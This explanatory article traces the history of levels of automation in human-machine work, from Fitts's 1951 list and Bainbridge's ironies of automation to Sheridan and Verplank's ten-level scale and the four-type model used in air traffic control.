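# Levels of automation: the ten-level scale, the four-type model, and their extension from single tasks to whole organisations

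## Dividing work between people and machines before 1978

A level of automation describes how a person and a machine divide a piece of work between them. On a typical scale, the person does everything at the lowest level and the machine does everything at the highest. At a level in between, the machine might propose an action and wait for approval. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. Other groups have since written levels for cars, telecom networks, AI agents and whole companies. The idea came from researchers in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, and it addressed problems they had already met in cockpits, factories and control rooms.

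The practice of automation is older than the word, which Clough, Abrams and Anderson (1965) dated to 1949 in *A Practical Approach to Automatic Production*, a guide for small Canadian manufacturers. According to a 1960s encyclopedia article, *Automation*, popular writers applied the word to machines as varied as combine harvesters and forklifts. Technical writers wanted to keep it for machines that correct themselves by feedback, and for production lines that move a part from one machine to the next without anyone handling it. People who study levels of automation use the word broadly, to mean having a machine do work that a person did or could do.

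A task is a piece of work, such as landing an aircraft. It involves several functions (reading the instruments, choosing a rate of descent, moving the controls). Deciding which functions go to people and which to machines is called function allocation. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, de Winter and Dodou (2011) treat functions, tasks and jobs as near synonyms in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

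### Fitts's list

Research on function allocation began with air traffic. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) drew up a research programme for the American board planning the next generation of traffic control. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists. To plan research on future controllers, they needed some idea of what those controllers would do, so they compared the strengths of people with those of the machines of the day in eleven statements.

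| People did better in 1951 at | Machines did better in 1951 at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
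| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Some of these entries rested on measurement. In one experiment that the group cited, pilots sat blindfolded until they lost their bearings, then saw their instruments and had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, much longer than an autopilot would have taken. Other entries, the group admitted, were little better than informed opinion. The group also warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build later, and the left-hand column has since become outdated. By 2011 de Winter and Dodou could point to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, and to computers that beat people at recognising faces under some conditions.

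Read literally, Fitts's list is a procedure for assigning each function entirely to whichever side performs it better. William Rouse, an engineer who worked on computer aids for pilots, objected in 1994 that either a person or a computer could perform many functions acceptably. A function therefore need not belong permanently to one of them, and could pass back and forth as conditions change. Another objection, which de Winter and Dodou trace through several critics, is that the comparison is biased against people. Anyone who can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's can, in principle, build a machine to perform it, so the person comes out worse in any comparison precise enough to judge. Fitts had seen this paradox by 1962, when he also wrote that he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all.

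De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend it as a rough law that engineers usually automate a function once a machine outperforms people at it. That seems right, but the law covers only functions that pass from people to machines, so it does not help with Rouse's cases, where a person and a machine perform a function together.

The 1951 report was less all-or-nothing than its reputation. Five pages before the list, Fitts and colleagues described four possible futures for the controller, which differed in how much people took part in control. In the first, the system was fully automatic and people only built and maintained it. In the second, people monitored an automatic system and took over in emergencies. In the third, semi-automatic machinery did most of the work while people performed certain critical functions. In the fourth, people kept control with the help of better computers and displays.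 These four futures already formed a short scale of automation, but engineers remembered the list instead.

### Supervisory control

Computers made it harder to assign each task wholly to a person or a machine, and the problem appeared early in remotely operated machines. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth who steers a mechanical arm there by hand sees the result of every movement late and may knock something over before the picture arrives. One way around the delay is to put a computer at the far end and send it instructions instead of movements. William Ferrell and Sheridan called this "supervisory control" in the title of a 1967 article in IEEE Spectrum.

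In supervisory control, a person instructs and monitors a computer, which controls the process and acts on its own for limited periods. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history of the field from 1940 to 1985, explains that the person sets goals and constraints, typically as rules of the form "if the sensors show this, do that". The machine then carries out the job with its own sensors, memory and motors, and reports back. Sheridan compared the person's role to that of someone who supervises a human subordinate in an organisation. He also traced the development of supervisory control in six stages, from a worker whose hands are on the job to one person supervising several processes at once, each with its own computer.

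A person and a computer can share control of a task or trade it. They share control when both work on the task at the same time, as when a person guides a remote arm towards a bolt while the computer keeps the grip steady. The computer may make the work easier or improve the performance beyond what the person could achieve alone. The two trade control when one hands the task over to the other. For example, a person may press a button to have the arm unscrew a nut using a stored program, and can take control back by intervening.

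Taking back control from the computer can be mechanically awkward. If the operator steers the arm with a hand-held replica, the replica stays still while the computer moves the arm, so the operator has to line up the two before steering again. The operator's knowledge of the job also falls out of date while the computer is in charge.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of what happens to a person in this position. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants that operators run from a control room. She began with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers make errors too, and they still leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, chiefly watching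 the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. This timing fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may now perform like a beginner. Such a decline in unused abilities is called skill loss. It affects knowledge as well as physical skill, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Fitts and colleagues had raised the same worry in 1951 about pilots who let equipment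 land the aircraft.

Operators can't use their skill without knowing the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm has to act on much less information. That operator lacks situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

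Mental workload is the demand a job makes on a person's limited attention and thinking. Automation may keep it low for hours and then raise it suddenly, when an out-of-practice operator has to diagnose a fault while also correcting his own clumsy adjustments. Bainbridge gathered mixed evidence on computer help. In one study, performance got worse with the computer's help because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

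People are bad at watching an automatic system, even though this sounds easier than taking over from it. Experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring gets worse when a system has worked well for a long time, because operators come to check it too little, a habit called complacency.

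Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, which is why the plant's owners installed it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough for the job in the first place, it is hard to see what standard the operator should use. Fitts and colleagues had wanted machines to monitor people instead. They pointed to the railways, which left the movement of trains to men but relied mainly on automatic devices to prevent collisions.

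These troubles later became known as the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch a machine work lose the awareness and skill they would need to take over from it. The "loop" is the cycle of observing a process, acting on it and seeing the effect. Morale also suffers. Sheridan feared that operators might stop feeling responsible for what their machines did. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there to stop them.

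She based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of the industry, and did not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. She did not oppose automation. If stopping the plant is simple and cheap, she wrote, it should stop automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only a machine can respond in time, and if no reliable machine exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators need regular practice at the controls or on a simulator. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need the operator to act, may require the most spending on training.

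All of this counts against allocating functions one at a time. Even if each function goes to the better performer, the person may be left with a job that nobody could do well. Bainbridge therefore agreed with those who thought Fitts's approach was no longer sufficient. Some later critics went further and denied that a machine can ever simply take a person's place in a function.

### What a scale has to settle

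If people and machines can share work in many ways, it is natural to try to rank those ways. Any classification scheme then has to specify what the person and the machine are dividing and along what dimension the division runs.

Bright (1957), in *Myths and Fallacies of Automation*, held that there was no such thing as an automatic factory, only degrees of automation. A year later he sorted production technology into 17 levels, from bare hands up to machines that anticipate what is needed and adjust themselves. The levels described steps in production, so one plant could contain many of them. The encyclopedia article *Automation* describes a pipe mill that another author had presented as an example of the automatic factory. The new line quadrupled output with 9 workers instead of 20, but it was a string of assorted pneumatic, mechanical and analog devices.

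Clough and colleagues borrowed a scheme from George and Paul Amber that rates a machine's level and degree of automation separately. The level, from 0 to 5, measures how far the machine replaces a worker's muscle and information processing. A hammer is at level 0 and a computer-controlled refinery is at level 5. The degree is the share of all operations that are automatic. For example, a machine that makes screw fittings is at level 3 because it repeats its cycle unaided. A worker has to load it, but the other eight of its nine operations are automatic, so its degree is 8/9.

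For a production line, they listed the machines' scores side by side instead of combining them. In their example, a conveyor (level 3, degree 2/2) connects the screw machine to a self-correcting machine (level 4, degree 9/10). Adding up the operations would give 19 automatic ones out of 21, but would not show that people still load the first machine and inspect what comes out of the last.

Both factory scales rank equipment by what it can do, so two refineries with identical computers would get the same score even if operators had to approve every change at one and could only watch at the other. To distinguish them, a scale has to rank how much say a person keeps over a decision, as Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels do.

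## The ten-level scale of 1978

The ten levels come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls remotely. The report reviews what engineers knew about operating underwater vehicles from a distance, particularly the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. The table of levels takes up three of its 188 pages. The report also covers undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages, the performance of human operators and theories of supervisory control.

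Engineers wanted remote machines because deep water is dangerous for people. *Superman*, a report by Brooks and Sheridan from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a hydrogen bomb that lay at the brink of an undersea canyon off Spain in 1966, with its parachute drifting in the current. A crewed submersible marked the bomb but became entangled and had to work free. It then kept its distance while an unmanned vehicle raised the bomb. However, remote arms were clumsy, and divers worked about four times as fast.

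Steering an arm from the surface also requires a good connection. A cable carries signals well, but at great depth its weight and drag hold the vehicle back. Sound needs no cable but is slow and carries little information. Brooks and Sheridan put its speed in water at about 1,600 metres per second and its capacity at 30,000 bits per second, a hundredth of what an optical fibre could carry. From a vehicle 1,600 metres down, a small video picture would begin to arrive after one second and take two more to complete. Earlier experiments on remote arms for space had found that a delay could make a task take four or more times as long.

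A robot that did the whole job alone would avoid the problem. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet had such a robot or knew how to build one. They proposed giving the computer part of the work instead, and the levels list the ways to do this. They also predicted that as computers took over some of the operator's functions, the rest would become more demanding.

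### The original table

Most authors quote a later version of the scale, with one line per level, which Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. The 1978 table was richer. According to Johnson and colleagues, who design teams of people and robots, it had one column describing the interaction, one for what the person does and one for what the computer does. Arrows between the columns showed which action leads to which. The table built every level out of six actions:

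- requesting options, when the person asks the computer what could be done
- getting options, which means working out what could be done
- selecting one of them
- approving the selected action
- starting it
- telling the person what happened

Only the person can request options, and only the computer can tell the other what it has done. Either can get options, select one and start the action, and at level 1 the person does all three. The scale includes starting an action but not carrying it out, which makes sense for a teleoperator because the arm's motors do the physical work even when the operator makes every decision. The scale therefore ranks how the person and computer share a decision, whereas the earlier factory scales ranked equipment.

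The table was titled "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". A decisive step is something like choosing whether to give a nut another half turn. Level 10 meant only that the computer had full control of one such step, not that it controlled the rest of the dive. The short list usually appears without this title, and Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers later applied the levels to everything a complex system does. The restriction to a single step matters because almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task, as a car that cannot cope with traffic can be at following an empty road.

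The wording changed too. At level 6 in the original, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 list, it allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Suppose that the vehicle 1,600 metres down communicates by sound, and that its computer waits five seconds before acting. A full picture of the situation takes three seconds to reach the operator, and an order to stop takes one second to travel back, which leaves the operator one second to look at the picture and decide. This five-second wait fits the 2000 wording but not the original.

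The short list also leaves out the person's column, so it describes only what the computer does. The fuller table was incomplete too. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 6 depends on the person being able to stop the computer, yet stopping is not among the six actions.

### Removing a nut at ten levels

Thurston Brooks, a master's student whom Sheridan supervised, built a system called SUPERMAN to try out supervisory control. It joined a mechanical arm to a computer and a panel of buttons, with which the operator could write short programs. One of the programs that Brooks and Sheridan print takes a nut off a bolt. The computer cannot know beforehand where the nut is, so the operator guides the hand to it and presses a button. The program then runs as follows:

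1. Grasp the nut and turn it through 180 degrees.
2. Pull back, and measure the force resisting the pull.
3. If the force is above a set limit, the nut is still on the bolt. Move forward again, let go, return the hand to its starting position and repeat from step 1.
4. If the force is below the limit, the nut is free. Stop.

The decisive step is choosing what to do if the nut resists the pull. The arm could turn it again, grip it harder, fetch an impact wrench or leave it alone. SUPERMAN did not offer all ten ways of making this choice, but one can easily imagine an arm that did.

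| Level | What the computer does | What happens with the nut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator thinks of the possible moves, chooses another half turn and starts it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists all four moves, and the operator chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists only "turn again" and "grip harder" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "turn again", and the operator may do that or something else |
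| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm turns the nut once the operator presses a button |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The arm turns the nut after a countdown unless the operator presses "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The arm turns the nut, and a report appears on the screen |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The arm turns the nut, and the operator can call up a report |
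| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The arm turns the nut, and a report appears only if the computer judges it worth sending, perhaps because the force was unusually high |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The arm turns the nut or does something else, whatever the operator wants |

The real SUPERMAN spans at least three levels of this table within a single job, depending on the mode and on which decision one picks. In a normal run, the computer decided for itself whether to turn the nut again, while a pointer on the screen moved down the program to show the current line. This is close to level 7, although the operator could also interrupt at any moment by pressing a button or pulling on the controls. In step mode, used for testing programs, the computer carried out one line each time the operator pressed the button, which is close to level 5. The operator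 decided without help whether the nut should come off at all, which is level 1.

Brooks and Sheridan also measured whether the computer helped. Two trained operators removed the nut by hand with four kinds of control, making five attempts under each condition. With the best control, a replica arm that let the operator feel the resistance the real arm met, people were faster than the computer. With the other three (a replica arm without the sense of touch, a joystick and a set of switches), handing the job to the computer saved time. Using the computer reduced errors such as collisions and dropped nuts with all four controls.

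Brooks partly calculated the times for computer control, adding the time that operators took to reach the nut by hand to the computer's running time, which he treated as constant. The tests also had no signal delay; a delay would have slowed the human operators and favoured the computer. Still, the tests show that a level alone does not determine whether automation is worth having, because the same program, at the same level, was slower than one kind of manual control and faster than three others.

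### What the ranking mixes

The numbers suggest that a single quantity grows from 1 to 10. In fact, different things change at different points on the scale.

From level 1 to level 4, what changes is who comes up with the options and how far the computer narrows them. The operator still makes the choice. Levels 5 and 6 differ in how the operator's consent works. At level 5 the arm stays still unless the operator agrees, and at level 6 it moves unless the operator objects. From level 7 upwards, the computer chooses and acts without consent, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Someone watching the arm at levels 7, 8 and 9 would see exactly the same movements. (Level 10 is less clear, because "ignoring the human" might also mean that the computer takes no orders.)

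A designer has to settle all of these matters and can combine the answers in many ways. The list contains four ways of supplying options (none, all, a few or one), three kinds of consent (approval, veto or neither) and four policies on reporting (always, on request, at the computer's discretion or never). That makes 48 combinations, and the scale names ten of them. Some of the others make no sense, but many are ordinary. For example, an operator might approve each turn of the nut and receive a report only on request, which would combine the consent of level 5 with the reporting of level 8. A footnote to the 1978 table mentioned that other variations were possible, and Johnson and colleagues accordingly built a hybrid of levels 6 and 8 for their own analysis.

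It is hard to place on the scale a very common arrangement in which a person picks a command and the computer carries it out from beginning to end. SUPERMAN worked this way whenever the operator pressed the button for a stored program. The arrangement belongs near the bottom of the scale if judged by who chose the action, but well above the middle if judged by who did the work.

Johnson and colleagues divide the actions in the scale into two kinds. Getting options, selecting one and starting it are parts of the job. Requesting, approving and telling are ways for two parties to coordinate, and they would disappear if one party did everything. A scale that combines the two cannot show whether a computer has become better at the job or has merely stopped consulting anyone.

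They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. If the computer filters the options and the operator has no other way of knowing what they are, the computer may have more influence than the person who chooses, even though getting options seems a lesser role. At level 3, an operator who sees only "turn again" and "grip harder" may never think of the impact wrench. The order of levels 8 and 9 is open to a similar doubt, because an operator at level 9 may hear about every serious fault, while one at level 8 who never thinks to ask for a report learns nothing. The order is most convincing from level 4 to level 7, where the person goes from starting the action to approving it, then to being able to veto it, and finally to having no say beforehand.

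Even if the order is right, the scale is only ordinal. Like finishing places in a race, the levels give an order but not the size of the gaps. Going from level 4 to level 5 lets the computer set the arm moving, while going from level 8 to level 9 changes only who decides whether a report follows. These steps have no common unit, so a system at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4, and an average of the levels of several tasks has no clear meaning.

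### What the levels leave out

The scale does not cover who sets the goal. Johnson and colleagues infer from the 1978 table that the person was always supposed to begin the activity, since only the person could request options. A computer at level 10 might therefore still be removing a nut that somebody told it to remove. Johnson and colleagues separate two meanings of autonomy that the levels do not distinguish. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do the job without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. Their hybrid of levels 6 and 8 is fully self-sufficient because it can get the options, select one and start it, but it has no self-direction because it does all of this at a person's request. The level number, 6 out of 10, suggests that it is semi-autonomous, which is not true in either sense.

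A level also does not measure how good the computer is. If Brooks had set the force limit too high, his program would have mistaken a nut still on the bolt for a free one, but its level of automation would have been the same. Moving up the scale is sensible only if the computer is reliable enough, which the engineer has to find out by other means.

A higher level of automation can be safer than a lower one. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded at once to a ground proximity warning but forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have escaped if a machine had retracted the brake automatically. It is hard to think of a reason to use the speed brake and full thrust together, so the pilots would have lost nothing by leaving that decision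 to the machine.

The scale also omits time, except for the veto period at level 6. A computer at level 7 might act alone for the few seconds that a half turn of the nut takes, or for the nut's whole removal, before it reports. The longer it acts without reporting, the more out of date the operator's knowledge becomes.

The time available to the person also matters. Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4. When another aircraft comes too close, the system announces "climb, climb, climb", but it cannot move the aircraft itself. Pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, but are otherwise expected to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. A pilot who cannot see the other aircraft has little real choice in that time, far less than an operator who has ten minutes to think about a suggestion to turn a nut. Both cases are at level 4 because the scale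 records who is formally entitled to decide, not how freely they can do so.

Finally, every level involves one person and one computer. On a real expedition, the operator of the arm might need a supervisor's permission, and a second computer might steer the vehicle. If the supervisor can veto a movement and the operator cannot, the step is at level 6 for the supervisor and at level 7 or above for the operator. The scale has no rule for choosing between these levels.

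### Sheridan's own view of the scale

Sheridan restated the levels several times. His 1992 version, which Inagaki reprints, joins levels with "and" or "or": the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, "and" narrows them down to a few, "or" suggests one, "and" carries it out if the person approves. The conjunctions show that some levels build on the ones before them while others replace them. The 2000 list has nearly the same wording. The main change that year was that Sheridan and his co-authors distinguished four functions, each of which could have its own level.

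He did not expect the scale to become a standard. Johnson and colleagues quote his remark that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Canellas and Haga (2020) quote his more recent explanation that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". This is consistent with the 1978 report, where the levels described the range of designs open to an engineer but did not include a method for choosing among them.

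Sheridan came to doubt that such a method was possible. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as arguing that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expected designers of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art and trial and error. If he is right, the ten levels are most useful early in a project, when they may help designers think of an arrangement they would otherwise have missed. The designers would still have to build it and test it with operators, as Brooks did with the nut, to find out whether it works.

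## The four-type model of 2000

The ten-level scale has no good place for a machine that does all the physical work of a job but makes none of the choices, like Brooks's arm when it ran a stored program. Radar does not fit either, because it collects information that no person could collect but neither decides nor acts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with such cases in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by giving each system four levels instead of one. Separate levels describe how far the machine acquires the information for a task, analyses that information, selects a decision and carries the decision out.

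### Origins in air traffic control

An earlier version of the model appeared in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which Wickens and Parasuraman edited with two colleagues. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, had asked for the study. Airlines wanted more capacity because even short delays were expensive, and computers had become good enough to take over some of the controllers' work.

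The panel behind the study had used the ten-level scale in a previous report. By 1998 it had concluded that the scale best fitted one part of a controller's job, deciding what to do. A controller also has to know where the aircraft are and where they are heading, and get instructions to the pilots. A computer can help with either of these tasks without taking part in the decision.

There was a practical reason to separate these parts of the job. The National Research Council panel listed four weaknesses of controllers, who miss rare events, tend to see what they expect, have trouble projecting complex flight paths forward in time, and can hold only so much in mind while working on a problem. Most of these are weaknesses in taking in information and keeping track of it. Given accurate information that stayed on a screen, controllers solved problems very well, and could do better than computers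 when a solution called for creativity or knowledge from another field. This suggests automating the handling of information heavily and decisions lightly, a combination that a single scale cannot represent.

The 1998 version had three scales, for information, decisions and actions. The 2000 paper split the information scale into acquisition and analysis. It also let the automation of action vary by degree, whereas the panel had allowed only manual or automated action.

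### What each type covers

The four functions correspond to four stages in a simplified account of how a person handles information. The person senses something, perceives it and holds it in working memory, decides what to do, and responds. The type of automation is the function a machine takes over, and each type has its own range of levels. The table gives examples from air traffic control.

| Function | Matching stage in a person | At a low level | At a high level |
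|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing | Radar shows the controller every aircraft in the same way | The computer chooses which aircraft to show |
| Information analysis | Perception and working memory | The computer extends one aircraft's path in a straight line | The computer works out when each pair of aircraft would meet and ranks the pairs by urgency |
| Decision selection | Decision making | The computer lists possible instructions | The computer chooses an instruction without consulting the controller |
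| Action implementation | Response | The controller speaks the instruction over the radio | The computer transmits it |

The level of automation can matter a good deal even when a machine only acquires information. A display may dim aircraft that the computer classifies as irrelevant, or leave them off the screen. A controller who distrusts the computer can still look at a dimmed aircraft, but may not realise that a hidden one exists.

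The 1998 panel rated information automation by whether the computer had six features: filtering information, sending it to the people who need it, transforming it into a more useful form, showing a confidence estimate, checking sensors against each other, and processing requests in ordinary language. A system with all six had a high level, one with none had a low level, and any other system was in between. This measure is crude because a computer that filters out aircraft without showing a confidence estimate gets the same intermediate rating as one that shows an estimate and filters out nothing.

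The ten levels could be applied unchanged only to decision selection, since words such as "approve" and "veto" have no obvious meaning for a radar. Even for decision selection the fit is imperfect, because from level 5 upwards the computer also carries out what it has selected, so the scale covers part of action implementation.

Later designers therefore wrote new levels for each function. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes a set that Save and his colleagues made for a European air traffic programme. Above a manual level 0, it has five levels for each of the two information functions, six for decisions and eight for actions, so a 4 for one function does not mean the same as a 4 for another. To fix this, Ruscio, Metge and other engineers at Airbus gave all four functions the same six levels, from 0 (no support) to 5 (fully automated), and tried to keep the meaning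 of each number constant (*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, 2024).

### One decision level, two different jobs

A system's four levels together form its profile. For example, two air traffic control tools for keeping aircraft apart might each propose a single instruction, such as turning a flight left by 20 degrees, which the controller may accept or replace with another action. Both tools would be at level 4 of the ten-level scale for decision selection, but their levels for the other three functions differ.

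| Function | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Low: the screen shows all aircraft in the same way | High: the tool dims every aircraft it considers irrelevant |
| Information analysis | Low: the controller spots a possible conflict and asks the tool to check it | High: the tool looks for conflicts itself and sounds an alert |
| Decision selection | Level 4: one suggestion | Level 4: one suggestion |
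| Action implementation | Low: the controller speaks the instruction | High: the controller presses a key and the tool sends the instruction |

Suppose a third aircraft lies in the path of the turn and the tool has wrongly classified it as irrelevant. The controller at the first centre has been watching all the traffic and has to say the instruction aloud, so there is a fair chance of catching the mistake. At the second centre, the tool has also dimmed the third aircraft, the only one that would reveal the mistake, and the controller can send the instruction with a single key press. The second centre does better when a busy controller at the first overlooks a conflict and never asks the tool about it.

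Ruscio and colleagues profiled a real tool, the arrival manager, which plans the order and times at which aircraft should reach an airport. It gathers flight plans, radar data and weather reports using criteria that controllers can see and change (level 3) and calculates the sequence automatically (level 5). It then proposes an adjustment, such as losing two minutes, for the controller to approve (level 2). The controller gives the crew all the instructions (level 0). The average of these levels, 2.5, does not usefully describe any part of the job.

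Sometimes a new product changes only one level. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system announces a manoeuvre, the pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus connected the two systems so that the autopilot flies it. Save rated the decision at level 4 out of 6 before and after the change, while action implementation rose from level 2 to level 6 out of 8. The crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre, can disconnect the autopilot, and must deal with air traffic control once the danger has passed. Some people outside the cockpit wrongly concluded that the pilot was no longer in the loop.

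Experts can still disagree about a system that has a profile. Inagaki had classed the same collision-avoidance system's announcement as a suggestion, at level 4 of the ten-level scale. Save classed it as a decision. Level 4 on his scale is the lowest grade of automatic decision making, and he stresses that the system gives the pilot a single, directed action.

Save also found that automation for controllers mostly acquired and analysed information, while automation for pilots mostly carried out actions. He attributed this to the controllers' work, which they spend monitoring, planning and talking. The pattern may not hold for aviation in general, because it comes from only 26 systems. Save, Tomasello and colleagues (2013) explain in *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* that the project deliberately picked innovative systems and left out well-established technology.

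### The design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. For the tool at the second centre, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Choose which functions to automate. Here the designers choose all four.
2. Choose a provisional level for each function, such as dimming irrelevant aircraft and suggesting one instruction.
3. Predict how these levels will affect the controller's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. These are the primary criteria. If the effects are bad, change the levels and return to this step.
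4. Apply the secondary criteria, which include how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost. Change the levels again if necessary.
5. Repeat until the design satisfies both sets of criteria.

The third step requires designers to consider the operator problems Bainbridge described before they build the system. However, the four criteria often conflict. Dimming aircraft gives the controller less to look at, which should reduce workload but may leave the controller less aware of the rest of the traffic. Automatic alerts prevent some oversights, but a controller who relies on them gets less practice at finding conflicts between aircraft. The procedure does not specify how much loss of skill is acceptable in return for a given reduction in workload.

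The 2000 paper calls the model "an objective basis" for these choices, which seems too strong. Two competent teams could follow every step and choose different levels because they weighed the criteria differently. In a companion article, *Designing automation for human use* (2000), Parasuraman reviewed mathematical models that might supply some of the missing numbers. He called combining the two approaches an important task for future research.

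Calling reliability secondary can also mislead. Complacency depends partly on reliability, so predicting it in the third step requires an estimate that comes up only in the fourth. In practice, reliability may determine which level of automation works best. For example, Save compared tools that looked for conflicts only when a controller asked with tools that raised alerts automatically. The automatic alerts helped more in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing or descending, the computer predicted their paths less accurately and produced too many nuisance alerts, so the lower level of automation worked better there.

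Reliability is also hard to estimate. The National Research Council panel warned designers against trusting a reliability figure such as 0.997 for a whole system. The figure is an average with a wide margin of error, it depends on guesses about human and software failures, and it leaves out events that nobody foresaw. For example, the panel doubted that any analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a backhoe would cut the power to New York's radar control centre. It thought designers could learn more by varying the assumed rate of human error and seeing when the result changed greatly. This can show where a system depends most on its operators, even if nobody knows how often they make mistakes.

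### How risk limits the decision level

For air traffic control, the National Research Council panel recommended high levels of automation for information, if the automation was reliable. For decisions, its advice depended on uncertainty and risk. Passing an aircraft to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a computer can decide to do it. An instruction to a pilot is riskier, because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. For these riskier decisions, the panel advised that automation should do no more than suggest one preferred action, which is level 4 of the ten-level scale. Designers who wanted a higher level would have to prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork, and make sure that people could recover from a failure.

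The panel also wanted controllers to carry out such suggestions by hand or by voice, to encourage them to review each one. For the same reason, it advised against loading instructions from the ground directly into an aircraft's flight computer and wanted the pilot to actively choose to accept each one. In the imagined example, this would favour the first centre's radio over the second centre's key. The extra effort may help, but a controller can presumably read out an instruction without taking it in, as Bainbridge's operators did when they copied down readings.

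A limit at level 4 assumes that the levels have an order, but the panel had also stated that it did not intend its scales as ordinal. This inconsistency does not undermine the advice, which depends only on the distinction between suggesting an action and taking it. The order of the ten-level scale is most convincing in the part that contains this distinction.

A bigger difficulty is that high risk is not always a reason to leave the decision to a person. Bainbridge had made this point about failures that unfold within seconds, and Inagaki about the speed brake in the Cali crash. The panel's limit therefore suits decisions where the controller has enough time and information to judge a suggestion.

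Automation can be too specific even when it only makes suggestions. Save describes two versions of an arrival manager that both left the decision to the controller. One displayed short codes, such as "G" for an aircraft that needed to gain at least two minutes. The other gave an exact speed and time to begin the descent. In principle, the exact version would have produced a more orderly sequence, but terrain and route layout often prevented controllers from doing precisely what it proposed, and they then had to ignore it altogether. They preferred the codes, which let them gain or lose the time in whichever way was practical.

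### Levels that change during use

A designer can let the levels in a profile change while the system is in use, for example when traffic becomes heavy. This is called adaptive automation, though some authors use that term only when the computer makes the change and use "adaptable" when the person makes it. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that, when controllers are overloaded, an arrival manager could move from level 2 to level 3 for decisions, so that its choices take effect unless the controller vetoes them. It could also move from level 0 to level 4 for actions, so that it sends arrival times to the aircraft without the controller. In quieter periods the controller would do this work by hand again.

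Changing the levels of automation could keep workload steady, reduce complacency and preserve the controller's skills. The National Research Council panel recommended considering adaptable automation wherever decisions were to be highly automated. But someone has to make each change, and everyone has to notice it. Making the change gives the controller an extra task when there is least time for it, but if the computer makes it, the controller may not realise who is now responsible for sending an instruction. Pilots already sometimes lose track of what their flight computers are doing, and the panel blamed problems of this kind for some accidents.

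### Whether the four functions can be separated

The model treats the four functions as a sequence, with information first and action last, but people often work in a different order. A controller who suspects a conflict looks for data that would confirm it, so a tentative judgment guides the search for information. The National Research Council panel's list of weaknesses included the tendency of controllers to see what they expect, so earlier conclusions affect even perception. The panel acknowledged that information and action interact through feedback, and separated them for convenience.

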